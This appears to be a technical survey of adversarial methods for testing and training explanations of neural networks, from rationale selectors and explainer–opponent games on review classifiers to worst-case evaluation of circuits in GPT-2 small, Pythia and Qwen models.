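
The table gives fidelity to a five-layer neural network, first on the original data and then on the shifted data. LIME fits linear models to the network's behaviour near individual inputs, and MUSE produces a set of rules for the whole network. The ROPE versions with several models divide the data into clusters and fit one model to each cluster.

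| Method | Bail | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
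| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

The single logistic regression lost almost no fidelity when the data shifted, but its fidelity was low to begin with. On the shifted bail data, it still agreed with the network less often than LIME or SHAP did. The versions with several models are more convincing because they had the highest fidelity on the shifted data in all three cases.

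These results do not isolate the effect of the opponent, since ROPE also differs from the other methods in how it clusters the data and fits the models. Fitting the same clustered models without an opponent would separate the two effects.

Another experiment came closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers used a logistic regression as the black box, so they knew its true weights, and built the explanations on the shifted data. A single ROPE model's weights were closest to the true ones, at a distance of 2.69, compared with 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. This black box was as simple as the explanation, so the result may not hold for more complex models.

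### An opponent that reads the unselected features

An explainer can also select a few features of each input instead of imitating the whole model. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, train such an explainer together with two other networks. One predicts the original model's output from the selected features, and the other, the opponent, predicts it from the unselected ones. If their losses are Lₛ and Lᵤ, training alternates between two steps:

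1. Update both predictors to minimise Lₛ + Lᵤ.
2. Update the explainer to minimise Lₛ − Lᵤ.

The explainer therefore looks for features that reveal the output while leaving as little evidence as possible for the opponent.

The opponent is there to stop the explainer from signaling the model's output through the positions of the words it keeps. Suppose the explainer keeps the first half of a film review when the output is positive and the second half when it is negative. The method replaces removed words with zeros, so the first predictor can infer the output from the position of the zeros without using any words. But the opponent receives the other half of the review, with zeros in place of the words the explainer kept, and can infer the output in the same way. The explainer therefore has to stop using this signal to hide the output from the opponent.

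Liang and colleagues prove that their objective encourages the pattern of selected positions to be independent of the output. They argue that if what the opponent sees carries no information about the output, neither does the pattern. In practice, the unselected features nearly always carry some information, so full independence is only an ideal.

The explainer also receives the original model's output. This is meant to tie the explanation to the model instead of to the text alone, but it makes the shortcut easier because the explainer is given the answer it would encode.

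The main experiment explained a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative by selecting ten words from each review. The researchers tested how often the selected words alone, or the unselected words alone, produced the network's original output, using both the original network and new models trained on such words. L2X and VIBI are earlier methods that train an explainer and a predictor without an opponent.

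| Method | Selected words, original model | Unselected words, original model | Selected words, new model | Unselected words, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.8% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 83.0% |
| L2X | 89.2% | 82.9% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| VIBI | 90.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% | 82.6% |
| Full method | 98.5% | 59.1% | 98.7% | 81.8% |
| Without the opponent | 78.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| Without the model's output as an input | 92.5% | 54.3% | 92.0% | 79.8% |

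Without the opponent, a new model could recover the output from the selected words 99.3% of the time, but the original model could do so only 78.3% of the time. The selection evidently contained a shortcut, a signal that a network could learn to use but that was of little use to the original model. With the opponent, the two figures were almost the same.

The 98.5% probably still overstates faithfulness, because an explainer given the model's output can pick any ten words that favour it. If the model rates a mixed review as barely positive, ten positive words will reproduce that output and leave out the negative words that nearly reversed it. Without access to the output, the explainer reached 92.5%.

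Training against an opponent also left information in the unselected words. A new model recovered the output from them 81.8% of the time, only slightly below the figures for methods without an opponent. The original model may have done much worse on these words, at 59.1%, because on IMDB the explainer learned to make the opponent predict the opposite class, not just to deprive it of information. Such words can mislead the original model, but a new model can learn to reverse the prediction.

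Hiding the evidence was even harder on images. The researchers selected 25 pixels from each handwritten 3 or 8, and a new model recovered the output from the remaining pixels 99.7% of the time. The opponent's loss had a weight of only 0.001 in this experiment, but a new model still recovered the output 93% of the time on photographs of gorillas and zebras, where the weight was 1. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so removing a small selection cannot remove it all.

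Twenty employees of Tencent, where most of the researchers worked, guessed the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words. Their answers matched the model's output for 93% of reviews with the full method and 84% with VIBI. The words therefore clearly indicated the output, but an explainer with access to the output can choose such words even if the model didn't rely on them.

### Agreeing on a meaningless signal

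Text classifiers can have a built-in explanation. In the usual design, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, a selector reads the whole text and selects a short part, called the rationale. A predictor then classifies the text from the rationale alone. Because the omitted words cannot directly affect the predictor, the rationale seems guaranteed to be a faithful explanation.

But the words left out can still affect the selector. Suppose it classifies a beer review using the full text, then passes on only a full stop if the review is positive or a comma if it is negative. The predictor learns which mark goes with which class, and the system classifies every review correctly. The selected mark accurately shows what the predictor used, but not how the whole system reached its decision.

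Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because it trains the selector and the predictor together to maximise accuracy, and the code is as accurate as a real rationale. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example, described in the paper as cherry-picked, in which a trained system correctly classified a review as positive about the beer's appearance but gave only a full stop as its rationale. Human annotators had marked the description of the beer's colour and head.

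In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles Adversarial Infidelity Learning. An opponent tries to predict the class from the words the selector leaves out. This discourages the selector from selecting only a full stop, because that would leave the real evidence for the opponent. However, it also rewards the selector for including every word that correlates with the class, whether or not the word is a reason for the label.

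### Rationales that work in every environment

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses correlations of this kind. A beer that smells good usually tastes good too, so a comment on the taste can predict the rating for smell without being a reason for it. The method needs training data from several environments, such as reviews of different brands, across which these correlations vary.

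A small example shows how the variation helps. A cause X₁ determines a label Y with 90% accuracy, and Y in turn determines X₂ with 90% accuracy. If both classes are equally common, X₁ and X₂ predict Y equally well. In a second environment, X₁ is 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%. When X₁ is 1, Y is still 1 with a probability of 90%, but when X₂ is 1, that probability rises from 90% to 92.6%. Only the link between the cause and the label stays the same in both environments.

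The method turns this difference into a game with three players. One predictor sees only the rationale, and the other, the opponent, also sees which environment the text came from. With L₁ and L₂ for their losses, the selector minimises

L₁ + λ · h(L₁ − L₂)

where h increases with the opponent's advantage and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If knowing the environment helps the opponent, the rationale's link with the label varies, and the selector has to look for different words.

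To test the method, Chang and colleagues added commas and full stops to IMDB reviews. The marks correlated with sentiment in the training data, but the correlation differed between the two training environments and changed sharply in the test data. An ordinary selector and predictor included the added mark in 78% of rationales and classified 72% of test reviews correctly. The three-player method never selected the mark and classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

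This test excluded Yu and colleagues' remedy because it would obviously fail. A mark planted among the unselected words would give the opponent a clue, so the selector would have to include the mark in its selection.

On beer reviews, they measured agreement with human annotations using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected words that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the system selected). The scores below are for 20-word rationales.

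| Aspect of the beer | Ordinary training | Opponent reads unselected words | Opponent knows the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

For appearance, the three systems' validation accuracies were between 78% and 83%, so accuracy gave little hint of the difference in the rationales.

This opponent cannot detect a code that works in every environment. If the selector selects a full stop as the rationale for every positive review in both environments, the rationale already determines the class. Knowing the environment then does not improve the prediction, so the code satisfies the invariance condition.

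### How selection creates a false correlation

Liu and colleagues study codes that arise even when the data contain no false correlation. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains full stops and commas, so a full stop doesn't help predict the class. If an untrained selector happens to pick a full stop in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, 60% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to associate full stops with the positive class. Training then pushes the selector to choose full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation. P(Y | Z) can therefore be 0.5 in the data while P(Y | Z, g) is not, where Y is the class, Z is the selected text and g is the selector.

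In an experiment on beer aroma, the selector chose 10% of each text without regard to the class. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment.

This experiment is weaker evidence for a code than it looks. The predictor trained on fragments did not do well on validation data, so it may have memorised its training examples. The other predictor was trained on full texts, not fragments, so its 58% score could underestimate how much sentiment the fragments contained.

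### Exposing and correcting the code

The attacker in this method is a second selector that reads the same review and picks words that make the predictor give the wrong class. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The attacker usually fails if the predictor relies on real praise, because most negative reviews contain none.

Training alternates between two updates:

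1. Train the attacker to select words that make the predictor choose a wrong class.
2. Train the original selector and the predictor to classify correctly. At the same time, train the predictor to give every class the same probability when it sees the attacker's words.

The attacker must select about as many words as the original selector, but the words it selects do not have to be adjacent, because meaningless signals are often scattered.

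Some negative reviews contain praise, which the attacker will select. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor can still learn from this praise. The predictor's best output for a phrase is the average of the training targets for that phrase, which are 1 when the selector picks it from a positive review and 0.5 when the attacker picks it from a negative one. If the phrase appears in every positive review and a fifth of the negative ones, the best output is (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 1.2, or about 0.92. The best output stays at 0.75 or above as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

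The same calculation gives 0.75 for a full stop, which appears in every review. The correction therefore makes an established code less useful to the selector without reducing it to chance, since real praise now gives a more confident correct prediction than a full stop does.

### Results on beer and hotel reviews

The table shows F1 scores for ordinary training and for training with the attacker. The percentages are roughly how much of the text the system selects. Liu and colleagues used beer data from which earlier researchers had removed the known correlations between aspects.

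| Reviews | 10% selected | 20% selected | 30% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 → 51.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 → 47.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 → 36.4 | not tested | not tested |

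Training with the attacker improved the score in all 12 settings. The largest gain was on hotel service, where accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, which again shows that accuracy is a poor measure of a rationale's quality. FR is a stronger method in which the selector and predictor share an encoder. Adding the attacker to FR raised F1 by 2.4 to 6.9 points on beer reviews and 0.2 to 2.9 points on hotel reviews at the 10% level.

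The size of the smaller gains is uncertain because the text experiments used a single random seed. On one graph dataset, F1 averaged over five seeds rose from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5. F1 also measures plausibility. A higher score makes a punctuation code less likely but does not show that the predictor uses every selected word.

The attack results test for the code more directly. An attacker trained alongside an ordinary predictor for beer reviews succeeded very often, so the predictor had learned signals that the attacker could reproduce in reviews of the opposite class. With the correction, the success rate was around 50%, roughly what one would expect if the attacker could find only neutral words and the predictor had to guess. If the predictor still treated a full stop as positive, even with a probability of 0.75, the attacker could fool it on almost every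 negative review.

### Comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues also used BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, as the encoder. At the 10% level, the attacker raised FR's F1 score on beer appearance from 26.4 to 33.6. Both scores are well below the 50.8 and 57.7 that the same methods reached with small recurrent networks. A more powerful predictor may be better at detecting subtle codes, but the BERT experiments also used different settings, so the cause of the lower scores is unclear.

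They then compared their systems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model from 2024, by asking it to state the sentiment and quote the relevant words. After fine-tuning, Llama had F1 scores of 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4 on beer appearance, aroma and palate. The small networks trained with the attacker scored 57.8, 66.6 and 62.0 when selecting 10% of the text. With two worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, Llama scored 15.7 to 20.6 on beer reviews and 41.1 to 51.6 on hotel reviews.

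Llama reads the whole review before it answers, and its answer need not depend on the words it quotes. Its F1 score therefore measures only how well the quoted words match those the annotators chose. This comparison does not test adversarial training on a large language model. Testing that would require a language model to classify each review from the selected words alone, with an attacker choosing other words from the same review.

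### What an opponent's failure shows

The opponents in these designs have different powers, so their failures support different conclusions.

| Opponent | What it can do | What its failure suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the data (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | Change the input to both models within set limits | The explanation responds to such changes as the black box does | Disagreement beyond those limits |
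| Reader of unselected features (Liang and colleagues) | Predict the output from what the explainer left out | The selection contains most of the evidence about the output | Whether the model used that evidence |
| Predictor that knows the environment (Chang and colleagues) | Use the environment as extra information | The rationale's link with the label is the same across environments | A code that works in every environment |
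| Second selector (Liu and colleagues) | Choose which words the predictor sees | The predictor does not rely on words found equally in both classes | False correlations already in the data |

Only the data shift changes the input. The second selector can only select from what is already in the input, so its successes are easy to interpret. If it fools the predictor by selecting a comma from the same review, the comma was not a good reason for the original prediction.

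*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) proves a theorem about a similar game. Merlin selects features to convince a classifier, Arthur, of the correct class, while Morgana selects features to trick him into the wrong one. If Arthur rarely fails against either, the selected features determine the class on some subset covering almost all the data, but this guarantee does not extend to the full dataset. In one example, Merlin shows a fish for one class and a fruit for the other, so fish as a group can be informative about the class even if an individual fish feature is not.

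In practice, a trained network has to play Morgana, and if it fails, that is evidence only about opponents of similar strength. The same limit applies to all the designs above. Adversarial Infidelity Learning trained its explainer against one opponent, yet a newly trained model recovered the output from the unselected words in 82% of reviews. The attack success rate of around 50% was measured with the attacker trained alongside the predictor. A harder test would freeze the finished predictor and train several new attackers against it, including larger ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues leave attacks designed against ROPE to future work.

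## Testing circuit explanations on worst-case inputs

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. It identifies the parts of the network that produced a prediction, whereas a rationale or saliency map identifies the parts of the input that affected it. Researchers test the claim by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains, usually on average over many inputs. An adversary can test the claim more strictly by searching for the inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree most. This adversary leaves the explanation unchanged, unlike the adversaries used to train explainers.

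### Circuits and resample ablation

A standard example is the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. After "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the model should predict "Erica". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP layers, which process each position separately. According to the published explanation, some attention heads identify the names, others detect the repeated name, and others suppress it.

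Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. An edge is one component's contribution to a later component's input, and a circuit can be a set of edges. Resample ablation tests such a circuit as follows.

1. Run the network on the original sentence and record its output.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, for example one with different names, and record what each component contributes.
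3. Run the original sentence again. On every edge outside the circuit, subtract the original contribution and add the corrupted one.
4. Compare the output with the one from step 1.

The edges outside the circuit now carry information about the wrong sentence. If the circuit alone determines the prediction, the prediction should hardly change. Setting those edges to zero would be simpler, but the network may never produce zeros there, just as photographs rarely contain the blacked-out regions used in deletion tests.

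The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) )

where P(w) is the full network's probability for the next word w and Q(w) is the circuit's. If the network is almost certain of one word, the circuit gives that word a probability of about e^(−D).

A circuit can have a low average divergence from the network and still fail completely on some prompts. In a hypothetical example, two circuits are tested on 100 prompts on which the network is almost certain of the right name. Circuit A has a divergence of 0.23 on every prompt, so it always gives the right name a probability of about 79%. Circuit B has a divergence of 0.05 on 98 prompts and 9 on the other two. Its average is (98 × 0.05 + 2 × 9) / 100, which is also about 0.23, but it gives the right name a probability of about 0.01% on those two prompts.

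### Three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in the indirect-object circuit and two other circuits from earlier work. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation should describe next.

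The earlier tests used matched pairs, in which the corrupted sentence kept most of the original. For the indirect-object task, the place and the object stayed the same and only the names changed. The new study also paired each of 1,000 original inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. The table gives divergences in natural-log units.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
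|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit resembles the invented circuit B. Its worst divergence is 15 times the mean and more than 15 standard deviations above it. With mixed pairs, even its mean divergence is high.

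Whether the mixed test is fair depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published mechanism never uses the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should not matter. A defender could reply that the original tests supported the circuit only with the rest of the sentence held fixed. The matched results avoid this dispute and still include severe failures.

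The search used random sampling rather than a gradient-based attack, so the true worst case could be worse than the one it found. Random sampling gives a probabilistic guarantee for percentiles of the divergence, but not for its maximum. For example, with 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sixth-highest divergence is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. The sentences also used only eight objects, so the circuit may also fail on sentences with other objects.

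### Which inputs failed

The indirect-object circuit often failed when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. In the ten worst matched pairs the paper lists, eight of the gifts are a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and two are basketballs. The full network predicted the correct name each time, while the circuit predicted the giver, usually with high confidence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and become active in romantic ones.

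The corrupted sentence also affected the results. In the worst mixed pair, the gift was a basketball. Five of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted sentence, in which Daniel gives a drink. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs shared one corrupted function, with a parameter called "file". In most of these, the circuit predicted "file", although the original function had no such parameter. So some of the information that determines the answer must travel along edges that the circuit omits.

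The greater-than circuit did better. Its most likely year matched the network's in all ten of its worst mixed pairs. The divergence was highest when the original year was late in the century, such as 1694, and the corrupted year ended in 01. Only five endings are valid after 94, but 98 are valid after 01. If the network spread its probability evenly over the valid endings, an output meant for 01 would diverge from one meant for 94 by log(98/5), or about 3.0. The worst measured value is higher, so the real outputs are less even, but one could still predict from the task which pairs would diverge most.

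The greater-than task also makes large divergences less likely, because many endings are valid and two outputs can differ but still overlap. An indirect-object sentence has only one correct name. With matched pairs, the greater-than circuit's worst errors were minor. For a start year of 1520, the network favored round endings such as 30, while the circuit favored 21. The circuit seems to lack the network's bias toward round numbers, but 21 is still a valid ending.

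### Circuit size after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the saliency maps of image classifiers sparser, so it might also make the circuits in language models smaller. Elimadi (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

All seven models started from the same trained network and continued training on the same billion tokens of web text. One trained only in the ordinary way, and the other six also trained on inputs perturbed by ten steps of projected gradient descent. The attack changed the vectors that represent the words by up to 5% to 10% of their average length. Every model still solved at least 99.4% of the indirect-object prompts. Four of the six adversarially trained models also passed a check that their robustness was not limited to weak attacks.

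Elimadi measured how simple the representations were by training sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The most robust model used 1,196 features on the task, compared with 1,612 for the standard model, and the autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error.

To find the circuits, Elimadi scored all 32,491 edges of each model with a method based on Integrated Gradients and kept the k highest-scored ones. The faithfulness of the result is

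F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupt) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupt)

where Y is the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully corrupted network and 1 if it fully recovers the original behaviour. The table shows the smallest tested number of edges that reached each level.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Most robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
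| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A rough explanation needs fewer edges for the standard model than for the robust one. But a nearly complete explanation needs 49% of the standard model's edges, which barely simplifies the model, compared with 6% of the robust model's. The other three qualifying robust models also reached 95% with 2,000 edges, as did a robust model trained on a different collection of web text.

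However, simpler representations did not reliably predict smaller circuits. As the training attack grew stronger, the models used fewer and fewer features on the task, but every robust model still needed 2,000 edges to reach 95%. Two robust models used almost the same number of features, 1,370 and 1,371, yet one needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% and the other needed 2,000. Each circuit size tested was roughly double the previous one, so smaller differences would not show up.

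The exact sizes are also unreliable. The robust model's faithfulness was 97% with 2,000 edges, 92% with 4,000, and 98% with 8,000. Elimadi measured each model once, on 200 prompts.

This result is encouraging but limited evidence that robust models are easier to explain mechanistically. It covers one small model and one task on which the robust and standard versions performed equally well. On the greater-than task, the robust model scored 0.44 and the standard model 0.67, so adversarial training also affected what the model could do. Because F(k) is an average and the study did not look at worst cases, the 2,000-edge circuit could still fail on every sentence of a particular kind, such as those that mention a kiss.

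### Wrong or incomplete

A circuit that fails on some inputs could describe a mechanism the network doesn't use, or the right mechanism with parts missing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues provide a way to tell these cases apart. They varied the inputs used to find a circuit while keeping the task the same.

The model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five words and a target, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers sorted the words into four sets by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth set that mixed words from the others. They used ACDC, which removes edges whose ablation barely changes the output, to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

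Most of the variation between circuits in the largest model came from repeating the search. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38% of their combined edges, barely more than the 37% average for circuits from different bands.

Some circuits also failed on inputs unlike those used to find them. In the largest model, circuits found on common words were right on 72% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

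To check whether the extra edges carried out a separate computation for one kind of word, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five sets. In the largest model, this core recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in just one set raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others. Edges specific to one kind of word should have helped much less on the others, so the failing circuits were mostly incomplete. The same test did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

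The same test would also work for the indirect-object circuit. If edges found on sentences about kisses also improved predictions on sentences about computers and snacks, the published circuit would be incomplete. If they helped only with kisses, the network would be using an additional mechanism for romantic sentences, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect. They left explaining these failures to later work.

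The strictness of the test may also explain part of the failure, because it kept only the chosen edges. Many studies use a more lenient test that keeps every outgoing edge of a chosen component. For the core in the largest Pythia model, this change alone raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A circuit can thus contain the right components but omit connections between them.

Two circuits can be equally accurate on average but fail on different inputs, so their worst cases can differ. In the four larger Pythia models, the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of prompts.

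### Using worst cases to find circuits

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed in 2024 that the search for a circuit should itself take worst cases into account. No published work seems to have tested this idea on a language model. The closest work, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), studies small image networks. Its method starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It removes a component permanently only if a formal verifier proves that the remaining circuit matches the network, within a set tolerance, on every input in a small region.

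On MNIST, only 19% of the circuits found by the usual sampling method met this standard across the whole region, while all the verified circuits did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13. A second version covers every replacement value that inputs from a region could produce in the removed components, which addresses the problem of the misleading corrupted sentence. However, finding one verified circuit took about 10 minutes on MNIST and 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with less than a second by sampling. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

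Another kind of guarantee does scale to GPT-2 small. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the voting idea behind certified pixels to the examples used in the search. The method repeatedly deletes a random set of examples and searches for a circuit using the rest, then keeps the edges that nearly every search selects. If each example has a 90% chance of deletion, any five particular examples are all deleted in 59% of searches. Changing those five can therefore lower an edge's share of the votes by at most 41 percentage points, such as from 95% to 54%. The edge would still have a majority, although the method could then abstain on it. On language tasks, these circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. But the guarantee only covers which edges the search selects, so even a perfectly stable circuit could consistently fail on a few sentences.

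Searches in larger language models still rely on averages. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) looks for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It accepts a circuit if its mean divergence is at most 20% of the mean divergence with every component ablated. If full ablation gave a mean of 5 in the invented example, circuit B would easily pass with 0.23, despite its two total failures. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) found that faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one, even when both are the same size and come from the same search method. In one set of misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new prompts.

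A search could use a high percentile of the divergence instead of the mean, without needing a verifier. Testing each edge of GPT-2 small once on 1,049 sentence pairs would take about 34 million runs of the network. The finished circuit would also need a final test on new sentences, because the search could overfit to the ones it used. Searching over whole attention heads and MLP layers, as in the Qwen3 experiments, would require far fewer tests but cannot show which connections between them matter.
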